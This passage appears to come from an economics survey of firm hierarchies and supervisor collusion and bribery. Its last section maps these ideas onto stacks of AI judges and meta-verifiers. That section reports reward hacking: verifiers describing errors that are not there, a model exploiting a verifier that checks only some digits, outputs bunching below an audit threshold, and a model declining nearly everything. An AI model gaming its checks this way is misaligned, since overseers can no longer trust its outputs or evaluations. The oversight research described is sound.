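
Each unit added to the fine lowers the price the owner pays by one unit. With a fine of 2 she pays 4, the same as she would without a supervisor, and similar fines for the managers above him would keep the price at 4 however many levels there are. The supervisor never pays the fine, because he always makes the higher offer. But when the owner prefers to leave some expensive jobs undone, the supervisor would sometimes have to bear a real loss, which limited liability rules out.

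A right to quit protects a manager just as well. If he can resign after hearing the worker's answer, he can offer 2 and leave before the fine is due. *Buying Opinions* (2022) makes the general point that, in a standard model of hidden effort, an agent who can leave after privately seeing the result of his work is in effect protected by limited liability, because no contract can make him worse off than leaving would.

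The order in which people sign contracts matters for the same reason. A supervisor who negotiates with the worker first can offer the worker 2 and sign with the owner only if the worker accepts. Fines don't deter him, because he signs only when he knows he can deliver, so the owner must again pay 6 if she wants the job done every time.

### When delegation costs nothing extra

Delegation does not always add a markup. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found conditions under which an owner who delegates earns as much as one who deals with everyone herself. Contracts must run from the top down, so that each manager commits himself before he communicates with his own subordinates. Managers must be risk neutral (they care only about average earnings) and able to bear losses. A superior must also be able to monitor either what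 a manager pays his subordinates or how much of the work he does himself.

Their manager is also a producer, which adds a problem that the supervisor in the earlier example didn't have. Suppose a lead supplier and a subcontractor can each do the job, and each has a cost spread evenly between 2 and 4. A buyer who wants to attract everyone with a cost up to c must pay c to all of them, including those who would have accepted less. With costs spread evenly, these extra payments make the virtual cost 2c − 2.

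If the lead supplier's own cost is 3, the owner counts it as 4. She wants the subcontractor to do the job whenever his virtual cost is below 4, meaning his true cost is below 3. The lead supplier counts his own cost as 3, because his rent is no loss to him. He passes the job on only if the subcontractor's virtual cost is below 3, meaning the subcontractor's true cost is below 2.5. The subcontractor therefore gets the job a quarter of the time instead of half.

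The owner can correct this by charging the lead supplier 1 whenever he does the job himself. If she can see what he pays the subcontractor, she can instead give him three quarters of the job's value after that payment, plus a fixed sum. Each unit he pays out then costs him only 0.75, so a subcontractor's virtual cost of 4 counts as 3 to him, the same as his own cost. In both cases, she sets the fixed sum low enough to recover his expected gain from the subcontract. He must agree to the terms before he learns the subcontractor's cost, and he may lose money if that cost is high.

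Melumad and colleagues found that the conditions on monitoring and timing are generally necessary as well as sufficient. One exception is a product that needs the two suppliers' inputs in fixed proportions. The lead supplier then can't take work away from the subcontractor, so the owner doesn't have to watch how they divide it. In a later survey, Mookherjee adds that the lead supplier would still want to produce too much, because his rent is a benefit to him but a cost to the owner. Mookherjee suggests this may explain why some managers build empires.

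In McAfee and McMillan's model, the manager's ability to bear losses is the condition that fails. The three-level example also fails the monitoring condition, because the owner can't see what her managers offer. In that example, fixing either condition would be enough. A manager who does none of the work has no cost of his own to hide. If the owner can see his payments, she can refund whatever he pays the worker, up to 4, and add 0.01 for a finished job. He then offers 4 without any threat of a fine.

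An owner can also restrict in advance what a manager may offer. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) shows that such restrictions can produce any outcome that direct dealing could, as long as the worker would still accept and answer honestly if he knew everything the manager knows. The supervisor in the example has no private information about himself, so the owner loses nothing if she can order him to offer 4. In some other cases, delegation does worse than direct dealing. For instance, when one of two partners has to make the offer that dissolves their partnership, no restriction on that offer guarantees that the asset goes to whoever values it more.

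### Many levels

In papers from 1997 and 2001, which Mookherjee summarises, he and Stefan Reichelstein extended the favourable result to hierarchies with any number of levels and branches. Contracts first pass down the hierarchy, and each manager commits himself before making offers to the people below. Each manager then adds up the cost reports he receives and passes a single figure up. The top sets a production target, which managers divide among their subordinates. Each manager's pay depends on his unit's profit after payments to the units below.

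The three conditions on timing, risk and monitoring must hold at every level, and nobody may collude. The hierarchy must also match the technology, with each department producing a distinct input at constant unit cost, so that one figure is enough to describe it to the level above. If all this holds, the owner earns as much through the hierarchy as by dealing with everyone directly, and the hierarchy's size has no limit. Mookherjee compares the construction to Calvo and Wellisz's copying argument, since it takes an arrangement that works for one manager and repeats it at every level.

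Mookherjee doubts that the conditions describe ordinary managers, who dislike risk and have limited savings. Managers who dislike risk want extra pay for facing possible losses, so delegating to them can be expensive even if they are rich enough to pay a fine. He thinks the result applies, if at all, to settings such as defence procurement, where the contractors are large corporations. When payments are monitored, managers also have a reason to inflate them in return for kickbacks. He wrote in 2006 that these weaknesses suggest costs that grow with the scale of the firm, though explicit models of this were "still awaited".

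### What random monitoring can do about private information

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, supervisors check effort but don't set pay. Mookherjee (2006) notes that this separates their work from the research on delegation. If the owner sets the pay scale herself, she pays each employee a rent because of private information, but no manager can add a markup to it.

In the standard example, suppose effort costs some employees 1 and others 1.5, and the firm can't tell them apart. To keep them all working under random checks, it must pay everyone 7.5 instead of 5. The wage cost per production worker then stays below 9.38 at any depth, which is less than the 10 each one brings in, so the firm can still grow without limit. McAfee and McMillan's limit therefore doesn't hold under random monitoring in Calvo and Wellisz's setting. It arises in a different setting, where managers buy work from the people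 below them on terms their superiors can't see.

Many firms have features of both settings. A payroll department may pay every worker directly while a manager asks for a budget of four days for a job he expects to take two. He can keep the extra two days as slack.

Random checks help if they reveal the terms a manager offers or the time a job takes. In the three-level example, suppose the owner discovers one offer in five, and a supervisor caught offering only 2 forfeits his pay while the owner covers the worker's wage. The price that makes the supervisor offer 4 then falls from 6 to 5.33. Similar checks on the director reduce his price from 10 to 7.56. Each manager now multiplies the gap above the low cost by 1.67 instead of 2, so the markup still compounds, but more slowly.

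## Bribes and collusion between supervisors and the supervised

A random check deters shirking only if the supervisor reports what he finds. Calvo and Wellisz assumed that he always does. But a worker who is about to lose a week's pay can offer the supervisor some of it to hide what he found. Economists call this collusion, whether the supervisor gets a bribe or a favour in return. If the owner relies on wages alone to prevent it, they have to rise so steeply that they limit the size of the firm. The owner can also use cheaper methods, and whether a limit remains depends on how well they work.

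### Evidence that a supervisor can hide

Most work on the subject starts from Jean Tirole's 1986 model, which Mookherjee explains in detail. A worker's output is the sum of his effort and his productivity, and the owner sees only the total. A highly productive worker can put in little effort and pass for a less productive one who is working hard, so the owner has to pay him a rent to make full use of his ability. She can also hire a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of the worker's productivity and can hide it but not forge it.

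The threat of bribery can also cancel the savings from supervision for the job that costs a worker 2 or 4 with equal probability. Without a supervisor, the owner pays 4 every time. Suppose that when the cost is low, a supervisor finds proof of it half the time. The owner can then pay 2 instead of 4 for one job in four, which saves her an average of 0.5 per job. But the worker would pay the supervisor up to 2 to hide the proof. To outbid him, the owner must pay the supervisor 2 each time he produces proof, which also averages 0.5 per job and uses up the whole saving.

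The owner can recover the money if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and can afford losses. Suppose he would do the work for a steady 0.1 per job. She charges him 0.4 per job for his post, and he earns an average of 0.5 in rewards. He still ends up with 0.1 on average, and she is as well off as she would be with an honest supervisor. A supervisor who dislikes risk would pay less than 0.4 for uncertain rewards, and collusion costs her the difference. If he has no savings, she can't charge him anything.

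Tirole found that the owner does best by both rewarding the supervisor for proof of high productivity and weakening the worker's incentives, so that the worker has less rent to protect. Even a supervisor who refuses to bear any risk can be worth hiring if his wage is low, because he will still produce proof that a worker's productivity is low, which he and the worker both want the owner to see.

Collusion does more harm when the supervisor can forge evidence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier working paper, describes an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and can forge evidence to understate the number of faulty ones. The engineer and the worker will always choose the report that pays them most in total. If the owner observes nothing else about quality, the report is worthless to her. This result depends on the details of the model. *Redundant Bureaucracy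 or Efficient Supervision* (Xiong, 2022) credits Sandeep Baliga with showing in 1999 that a supervisor can be worth employing even if nobody can verify his reports.

For signs that such coalitions exist, Tirole also cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their shops, because the foremen usually sided with their workers. Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours instead of money. This helps the owner if favours are inefficient. If a worker gives up 2 to do a favour worth only 1 to the supervisor, the owner can outbid it with a reward of 1.

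### What it takes to refuse a bribe

This calculation adds bribery to the standard example and does not appear in Tirole or the later literature. A supervisor finds one of his five workers idle. The worker will lose his wage of 5 if the supervisor reports him, so he would pay up to 5 for silence. The owner checks one of her five supervisors at random. If she checks this supervisor, she discovers the deal and withholds the supervisor's wage.

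A supervisor who accepts a bribe of 5, the worker's wage, loses his own wage with probability 1/5. He refuses only if his wage is at least 25, which is the span of 5 times the worker's wage. A manager who discovers that a supervisor took a bribe can then demand up to 25 for keeping quiet, so the manager needs a wage of 125 to report it instead, and his own boss needs 625. Wages therefore rise at each level by a factor equal to the span, which is steep enough to limit the firm's size.

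A supervisor who has evidence against all five workers could collect 25 in bribes. He needs a wage of 125, which is s² times a worker's wage, to refuse them. The table compares these pay scales.

| Bribes each manager must refuse | Wages, from the bottom up | Cost per production worker at depths 1 to 4 | Best depth if each brings in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 6, 6.2, 6.24 | no limit |
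| From one subordinate | 5, 25, 125, 625 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 7 |
| From all five at once | 5, 125, 3,125, 78,125 | 5, 30, 155, 780 | 2 |

The owner can't remove the limit by choosing different spans. Narrower spans make each manager easier to check, but the firm needs more levels. If each manager must refuse a bribe from one subordinate, the wage cost per production worker equals the effort cost times the sum of the spans at all levels. Every new level adds at least 2 to that sum. At a revenue of 10 per worker, the owner earns at most 36, for example with three supervisors overseeing three workers each. At a revenue of 40, the best firm has more than 500,000 workers, so the limit matters mainly to firms with thin margins.

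Heavier punishment is less useful because it also raises the bribe. If the owner pays workers 10 instead of 5, a caught worker will offer up to 10, and his supervisor needs 50 to refuse. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who use auditors to control a manager. They found that the shareholders do not want the harshest deterrence available, because raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer the auditor.

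The owner could also withhold the worker's wage when she discovers the deal. The worker and the supervisor would then lose 5 more between them, so a wage of 20 would keep the supervisor honest. But a manager who discovered the deal could demand 25 from the two of them. The manager would therefore need a wage of 100 to stay honest, and his boss would need 500. Each new level would add 4 to the cost per production worker instead of 5, so the firm could grow larger, but its size would still be limited.

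Long careers deter bribes more effectively. Suppose a supervisor who loses his job also loses the rent of 4 he would have earned in each later week, and the worker can hand over only this week's pay. If the supervisor expects to stay for at least five more weeks, he would lose 25 or more, so a wage of 5 is enough to make him refuse. The same is true of every manager above him, so the firm can grow without limit. The deterrent fails if the worker can pay the bribe in instalments, because he too would give up future income to keep his job.

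### When the bribe itself is a punishment

So far the owner has tried to prevent every bribe, but she may do better by tolerating them. In the model in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement* (Mishra, 2000), an offender and a corrupt officer split the gain from hiding an offence equally. The offender therefore pays half of the avoided fine as a bribe, so corruption weakens the deterrent but doesn't remove it.

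Suppose the same happens in the standard example, so that a worker who would otherwise lose his wage pays half of it as a bribe. The owner can restore his incentive to work by paying him 10 instead of 5. If he shirks, he then has a one-in-five chance of losing 5, which just outweighs the effort he saves. If managers who shirk can also bribe their way out for half their wages, they must be paid 10 as well. The wage cost per production worker then stays below 12.5 however many levels the firm has. A firm whose workers bring in 40 can therefore grow without limit, whereas one that sets wages high enough to prevent bribes must stop at seven levels.

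Tolerating bribes costs the firm more when supervisors accept smaller ones. If the bribe is a tenth of what the worker would otherwise lose, the wage must be 50, and the ceiling on cost rises to 62.5. If a foreman covers for his friends for free, no wage will keep them working, because they lose nothing when he catches them shirking.

### Rewards and false accusations

The owner can also reward a supervisor for reporting a shirker. A reward of 5 matches the largest bribe the worker could offer, and the owner can pay it out of the wage she withholds from that worker. A manager who reports a supervisor for hiding evidence can get the same reward. If nobody shirks, the owner never pays these rewards. Wages can stay at 5 on every level, and the limit on the firm's size disappears.

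This only works if supervisors can't forge evidence. A supervisor who could forge it would double his income by accusing an innocent worker every week. If he accuses whomever he checks, working hard no longer protects anyone, so the workers have no reason to do it. He could also demand money from innocent workers in return for not accusing them.

Someone can review the accusations, but the reviewer may also take bribes or make false accusations. Strulovici studies a chain in which each monitor's accusation goes to another monitor for investigation. Investigating is costly and sometimes fails to uncover guilt. A monitor who finds real evidence will sell it unless his reward is at least as large as the punishment the accused would escape. He also needs compensation for the risk that the next monitor will accuse him falsely.

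A reward that large tempts a monitor to accuse without investigating. To deter this, his punishment for a false accusation must be larger than the reward, because the next monitor may fail to detect it. The next monitor's reward must then match this larger punishment. If honest investigations expose half of all false accusations, a reward of 5 requires a punishment of 10, which requires a reward of 10 for the next monitor and a punishment of 20 for him. The reward doubles with each monitor and reaches 5,120 after ten more.

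Strulovici proves that if rewards have an upper limit and investigations can miss guilt, truthful investigation is impossible anywhere in a bribe-proof chain. The result holds even if only neighbours in the chain can collude. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically.

The theorem comes closest in this literature to proving that long chains of monitors fail, but it does not imply a limit on firm size. Strulovici's chain has no end, whereas an accused worker in a firm may be able to appeal directly to the owner, who has no reason to take bribes. Suppose she uncovers half of all false accusations. A supervisor who invents one gains a reward of 5 if she misses it and loses his wage of 5 if she catches it, so he gains nothing on average. If everyone works and nobody lies, there are no appeals, so reviewing them takes none of her time.

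Mishra's *Optimal Enforcement Policies Under the Threat of Collusion and Extortion* likewise finds that something like an appeals process can prevent both bribery and extortion. But if appealing costs the accused more than he gets back, the best policy may involve too much enforcement or too little.

### Bribes paid in advance

An agent can also bribe a supervisor not to look for information in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to include this kind of bribe. They find that the owner can sometimes ignore the threat, depending on how likely supervision is to produce information and how much it costs.

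In the standard example, each worker would pay up to 1 a week for permission to idle, because avoiding work is worth 1 to him. Five workers can therefore offer the supervisor 5, and he also gains 1 by avoiding his own effort. He would need a wage of 30 for the wage alone to make him refuse.

A supervisor who is rewarded for reporting shirkers gives up no rewards by accepting this offer, because he earns none when all his workers work. But the rewards give him a reason to break the deal. He can take the workers' money, check one of them anyway and collect a reward of 5. If the workers expect this, they won't pay.

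The deal is safer if it can continue for months. It is worth about 5 a week to the supervisor after allowing for the risk that his boss catches him, so a one-off reward of 5 won't tempt him to end it. This fits Tirole's argument that long-run relationships help coalitions to form. He suggests this is one reason organisations use consulting firms and governments move civil servants between posts. But frequent moves also shorten the career that a supervisor would lose by taking a bribe, so the owner has to balance the two effects.

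### Outside auditors and planted offenders

Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are costly but never collude. They show that the best contract may include random external audits. Auditors are useful only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose.

Random external audits would also help the firm in the standard example. Suppose an outside auditor visits each supervisor and manager every other week on average, at a cost of 4 per visit, and always finds hidden evidence. A supervisor who takes a bribe of 5 then loses his wage half the time, so he needs a wage of 10 to refuse. His manager needs 20, and the next level 40. The wage step is now 2, below the span of 5. Wages come to at most 8.33 per production worker and audits to at most 0.5, so a firm whose workers each bring in 10 can grow without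 limit.

This solution assumes that something keeps the auditors honest. According to *Monitoring and Collusion*, a simple model predicts that an auditor's fees should depend on what she reports, but in practice her main incentive to report honestly is the threat of lawsuits. That threat comes from courts outside the firm, so the firm does not need another level of its own to supervise the auditors.

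The secret tests that Rahman proposed for lazy supervisors suggest a cheaper way to deter bribes. The owner can ask a worker to idle and offer his supervisor a bribe. If the supervisor accepts a bribe from one of these planted workers, he loses his wage of 5. If he accepts a real bribe of 5, he keeps it and has a one-in-five chance of losing his wage. He should refuse if at least four in nine of the idle workers he finds are plants. When everyone else is working, every idle worker he finds is a plant, so a wage of 5 is enough to make him refuse.

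The method can fail if employees expect corruption. Suppose the owner plants one worker in ten, but all the others also idle because they believe supervisors take bribes. Only one idle worker in ten is then a plant, so supervisors profit from accepting bribes and the workers' belief is correct. Strulovici adds that Rahman's scheme is vulnerable to collusion between the owner and the worker. For example, if the owner has promised the supervisor a reward for reporting planted idlers, the owner and the worker could deny that the worker was a plant and keep the money.

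### Adding levels or adding neighbours

Bribery could also limit a firm's size because collusion gets harder to detect as the firm adds levels. Mookherjee describes an example in which Datta shows this. The firm again judges supervisors by auditing their workers, and it detects collusion when audit reports from successive levels are inconsistent. Because spans are limited, the firm must add levels as it grows, and such inconsistencies become less likely.

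The standard example suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose the chance of exposing a corrupt manager at any level is 1/5 in a firm with two levels, 1/10 with three and 1/20 with four. To refuse a bribe of 5, first-line supervisors must be paid 25, 50 and 100 respectively. Growth therefore raises the pay of existing supervisors as well as adding better-paid managers above them. At a revenue of 40 per worker, the best number of levels falls from seven to two.

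Tsumagari's firm compares the reports of supervisors with overlapping duties, and it grows by adding supervisors at the same level instead of adding levels. Mookherjee reports that collusion doesn't limit this firm's size, because control losses don't build up from level to level. In the standard example, if comparing reports exposes a corrupt supervisor one time in five, he needs a wage of 25 to refuse a bribe. With five workers per supervisor, that adds 5 to the cost per worker, for a total of 10, which doesn't rise as the firm adds supervisors. The firm can grow without limit if each worker brings in more than 10 and comparing reports is cheap.

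Mishra compares the two arrangements using a law enforcement model in which every officer is willing to take bribes. In one of his examples, an offence is worth 15 to the offender, the fine is 16, and an officer who reports an offence gets a reward of 8. A lone officer prefers a bribe of 12 to the reward. The bribe is less than the offence is worth to the offender, so offending is profitable even if the officer catches everyone.

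Mishra then adds a second officer to watch the first, who faces a penalty of 20 for bribery. The second officer is also corrupt and hides the first one's bribes for 10. To make bribery worthwhile after paying this, the first officer has to charge offenders 16, so offending is no longer reliably profitable. If being certain of catching an offender takes an officer effort worth 1, the crime rate falls from 100 percent to 12.5 percent, although the first officer still takes a bribe from about 85 percent of the offenders he catches.

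In the other arrangement, both officers watch the public. An offender who bribes the first may have to bribe the second too, so he will pay the first only 7.5. That is less than the reward of 8, so the officer reports him. Bribery disappears, but the crime rate is 20 percent, because the two officers compete for the same rewards and each has less reason to look. In both arrangements some crime must remain, since officers who earn only from catching offenders would otherwise stop looking. Salaried supervisors whose bosses check that they are working don't have this problem.

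Mishra finds that a second layer is worth having only when the law keeps fines and rewards low and offences cause great harm. His comparison covers at most two officers, and he rules out deals between officers who share the same duties. Such deals would undermine Tsumagari's solution too, if every supervisor could agree with his neighbours to hide the same evidence.

In *Corruption, supervision, and the structure of hierarchies*, Mehmet Bac (1996) asks where in a hierarchy corruption is most likely. Bac finds that a hierarchy designed to minimise the number of bribed members can have only a limited number of subordinates, because monitoring is costly and there is a risk of internal corruption, meaning deals between supervisors and subordinates that destroy accountability. The best design may then consist of separate segments. This is a kind of limit on size, but it comes from minimising corruption.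 An owner who cares only about profit might accept more corruption to have a bigger firm.

If everyone has the same incentives, internal corruption has more scope in the upper part of the hierarchy than in the lower part. Bac reaches a similar conclusion about a chain of three people in *Corruption and Supervision Costs in Hierarchies* (1996). A flatter arrangement, with one supervisor watching two subordinates, makes monitoring cheaper but may increase the risk of collusion. In some cases, collusion makes full corruption unavoidable. If the top is most vulnerable, the owner should concentrate honest audits there, which a firm can afford because it has few senior managers.

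*Corruption in Hierarchies* (Carrillo, 2000) studies three-level organisations whose officials privately know how corruptible they are. Higher wages and stricter supervision may increase total bribery if the organisation fills senior posts by promotion, or if superiors choose how hard to monitor.

### Whether anyone has derived a limit from collusion

In 2009, Mookherjee concluded that economists still had no tractable model in which collusion and supervision together determine a firm's size and structure. He thought collusion was probably an important reason that larger organisations tend to be less productive and that middle managers earn large rents.

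Later work has studied collusion in more complicated settings without deriving a firm's size. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) considers a single supervisor with two workers. *Group Corruption via Sequential Bargaining in a Hierarchical Organization* (Kung, Wang and Wen) studies an outsider who tries to corrupt a group of officials through back-door negotiations. The bargaining passes from one decision-maker to the next regardless of the formal hierarchy, so an organisation chart may not reliably show who can make deals with whom.

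In *Who will watch the watchers?*, Xiang (2020) lets the designer choose who monitors whom in a group whose members can bribe their monitors. The best arrangement is a core-periphery network, in which central members have many monitoring links and the others have few. Models that give each employee a single boss can't produce this network.

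## Wages, effort and penalties when the supervisors are AI models

A model can write far more answers than people have time to read, so developers use other models to judge them. Those judges also make mistakes, and developers can use further models to judge the judges. This makes the developer much like an owner with several levels of supervisors. Some of the economics of such firms applies here too, but the costs differ. A training reward works like a wage but costs the developer nothing. The developer does pay for the models' effort, in computation, whereas employees bear the burden of effort themselves.

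### Stacks in current use

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack for writing mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so a grader has to read it. A generator at the bottom of the stack writes proofs. A verifier lists the errors in each proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A meta-verifier then judges whether those errors exist and justify the score. Mathematicians at the top scored samples of proofs and of the verifier's reports, and the developers used these scores to train the levels below.

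DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's reports, because the verifier could otherwise get full reward for guessing the right score of a flawed proof while describing errors that weren't there. With it, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels.

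*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a similar stack, but its meta-verifier uses an expert's notes on the same proof to check whether the verifier found the first fatal error and whether it reported any errors that don't exist. The meta-verifier's verdicts also serve as the verifier's training reward.

The idea goes back to recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complex for people to judge alone. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), people train the first model from their own feedback, and each trained model then helps evaluate its successor on harder tasks. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests chains of critiques of critiques, with both people and models as critics, but does not settle how many levels are worth having.

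### Rewards instead of wages

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely. The table compares this with the firm.

| In the firm | In a stack of model evaluators | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | Training reward | The developer pays no money for it |
| Effort | Computation spent on a check | The developer pays for it and can measure it |
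| Detection probability | Share of outputs that the next level checks | The developer chooses it |
| Limited liability | Lower bound on the reward | The developer chooses it |
| Right to quit | Nothing obvious | No reward is too low to accept |
| Bribe | Output that wins approval without merit | Nobody has to agree to it or pay for it |

Raising the reward may have no effect. Many developers train models with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for a group of answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the adjusted rewards are 1.73 and −0.58. They are the same if the good answer earns 100. Rewards that rise fivefold at every level therefore add no expense, whereas wages that did so would ruin a firm.

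The efficiency wage also loses its purpose. A model in training is penalised for thinking longer only if the reward includes such a penalty, and the rewards that Shao and colleagues describe do not. Without that penalty, even rare checks favour longer thinking if it improves a judge's scores at all, though training may take longer. In the standard example, the firm pays 5 to get effort that costs 1, while the developer pays only 1.

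Training rewards usually have a lower bound, but no law requires one. Shao and colleagues' scores run from 0 to 1, but another developer could set a minimum of −1,000. In a firm, a comparably large fine would make supervision almost free.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether large fines can replace frequent checks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from an imperfect judge and used a better judge to audit some of its answers at random. An audited answer got the better judge's score, minus a fine if the first judge had scored it much higher. They varied the audit rate and the fine together to keep the expected fine constant.

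| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | How often the trained model beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare audits with heavy fines barely improved quality. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, because a few heavily fined answers dominated each training update. The frequent audits also gave the model more scores from the better judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate deterrence. But auditing 5 percent of answers without any fine raised the figure only to 68.0 percent, so the fines seem to matter too. Escaping limited liability therefore looks less valuable in training than it would be in a firm.

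Checking only a random sample of answers can work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model had to replace a series of digits, and its verifier checked only the last two. Ordinary training raised the reward but made the answers worse. When random audits corrected the training signal, the model answered correctly more often and exploited the verifier less, even when only a quarter of the answers were audited.

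Wang and colleagues found weak evidence of the problem Calvo and Wellisz warned about with predictable checks. In one version, they audited an answer whenever two judges disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. Slightly more answers than expected then fell just below that threshold, an excess of 3.6 percentage points over random audits, though the margin of error included zero. Per audit, the random checks did about as well as the targeted ones.

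An employee's alternatives set a minimum for his wage, because he can resign. A model can't resign, but a developer can let it decline a question and choose the reward for declining, which may be set too high. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, gave a programming model a positive reward for declining in one trial, and it ended up declining nearly everything.

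### What the checks cost

Suppose the lowest level of judges checks every answer, and each level above re-examines one in s of the checks made below it. If each check costs β times as much as a check one level down, then

Total cost = base cost × (1 + β/s + (β/s)² + …)

The computation used by all levels of checking adds up in the same way as pay in the section on rising wages. If β is 3 and s is 5, the total never exceeds 2.5 times what the lowest level of checking uses, however deep the stack.

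A developer with a million answers to check each day, and staff who can examine 64 checks a day, would need six levels of models, because a million divided by 5⁶ is 64. If the number of answers grew 125-fold, the developer would need three more levels, but its staff would not have to spend more time checking.

| Cost of a check relative to the level below | Cost of six levels, as a multiple of the base | Ceiling |
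|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 4.8 times | 5.4 | 25 |
| 5 times | 6 | none |
| 10 times | 63 | none |

One experiment suggests how strongly a judge's accuracy could depend on its effort. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate a much larger judge. The versions wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before giving a score. Their agreement with the larger judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

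Each setting therefore used nearly five times as many tokens as the one before. If a stack moved up one setting per level, the tokens used per evaluator would rise by a factor of 4.6 and then 4.9, just below a span of 5. The third level would already use the highest setting. If every level above it did too, the whole stack would use less than about 3.1 times as many reasoning tokens as the base level.

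Higher levels may also have to read more per check. Suppose the second level reads an answer and a report on it, the third reads both and a report on that report, and so on. The cost per check then rises roughly in the ratio 1, 2, 3, 4. With a span of 5, the total cost still stays below 1.56 times that of the base level.

Liu and colleagues used four groups of eight processors to train the model that wrote the answers and another four groups to run its judges, so checking took as much hardware as writing the answers and training the model. At that rate, a stack with a step of 3 would require at most 3.5 times the hardware needed for the work and training alone, compared with 2 times for a single level of judges.

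The calculation assumes that each level checks only a sample. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues instead ran 64 verifications of each proof. If every verification then needed eight reviews, and every review eight more, one proof would require 4,096 checks at the third level. The span in the formula would be one eighth, and computation would quickly limit the depth. Developers can run repeated checks at one or two levels, but they have to sample in a deep stack.

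### A hierarchy of graders

Calvo and Wellisz worked out whether checking a sample is enough to keep every level of a firm diligent. The closest result for evaluators concerns people. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2016) studies a crowd of paid or student graders, each of whom can reduce their chance of error by working harder. One trustworthy supervisor can penalise a grader whose answer differs from hers.

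If she checks the graders directly, her work grows in proportion to their number. To have a one-in-ten chance of checking each grader, for example, she must check 100 out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of 100,000.

De Alfaro and colleagues arrange the graders in a tree. Everyone grades the same kind of item, and each grader shares one item with each person directly below him. A grader doesn't know which of his items his superior also grades, and he pays a penalty C if they disagree on it. No one does work solely to check others. The supervisor grades one item for each person directly under her, however large the crowd.

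Let f(e) be the effort it takes to grade an item with error probability e, let k be the number of items per grader, and let ε be the highest acceptable error rate, which must be below one half. They prove that every grader at every level keeps his error rate below ε if

C ≥ k·(−f′(ε))/(1 − 2ε)

Here −f′(ε) is the extra effort needed to reduce errors slightly at the acceptable rate. The depth of the tree does not appear.

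The proof starts at the top of the hierarchy and works down. A grader whose superior errs with probability r gains at least C·(1 − 2r) in avoided penalties for each unit by which he reduces his own error probability. The superior's mistakes weaken this incentive because he sometimes penalises a correct answer. But if r is below ε, the condition ensures that C is large enough to bring the grader's own error rate below ε too, and the same reasoning then applies to the people under him. The argument is sound. Like Calvo and Wellisz's copying argument, it takes an arrangement that works at one level and applies it to the level below.

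Graders' accuracy depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In one example, each grader answers five yes-or-no questions and the supervisor makes no mistakes. The example uses the effort function with which de Alfaro and colleagues prove that their condition can't be weakened, so halving a grader's error rate always takes the same extra effort, about 0.69 per question. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10 percent then requires a penalty of at least 62.5.

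| Penalty | Errors at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Far down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| 30 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | guessing |

At a penalty of 50, the graders miss the target but their error rate stabilizes. At 30, each level is noticeably worse than the one above, and by the fourth level all the graders are guessing. The threshold between these outcomes in this example is a penalty of 40. A cap on penalties can therefore bring back Williamson's compounding loss, and with it a limit on depth, even though nothing is wrong with the tree itself.

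Human graders might not accept the higher penalty. Far down the tree, a diligent grader disagrees with an equally diligent superior 18 percent of the time, so he expects to lose 11.25. He would quit unless someone compensated him. Models in training need no compensation, so the developer can set the penalty as high as the theorem requires, within the limits set by the noise that Wang and colleagues found.

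Graders must also know their level in the tree. If they don't, and everyone answers "yes" to everything, almost everyone has a superior who also answers "yes", so nobody gains by being honest. Graders who know their level can reason from the top down. Those directly under the supervisor have to be honest, so the graders below them do too, and so on down the tree.

A tree of graders copes better with careless superiors when graders give marks instead of yes-or-no answers. De Alfaro and colleagues penalise each grader by the squared difference between his mark and his superior's. If errors average out to zero, the expected penalty is proportional to the variance of the grader's own mark plus the variance of his superior's. A careless superior adds a fixed amount to the penalty that the grader can't affect, so the grader should work just as hard. The companion paper, *Incentives for Truthful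 Peer Grading* (2016), applies a similar tree to classes in which the instructor and every student grade a fixed number of submissions, whatever the class size.

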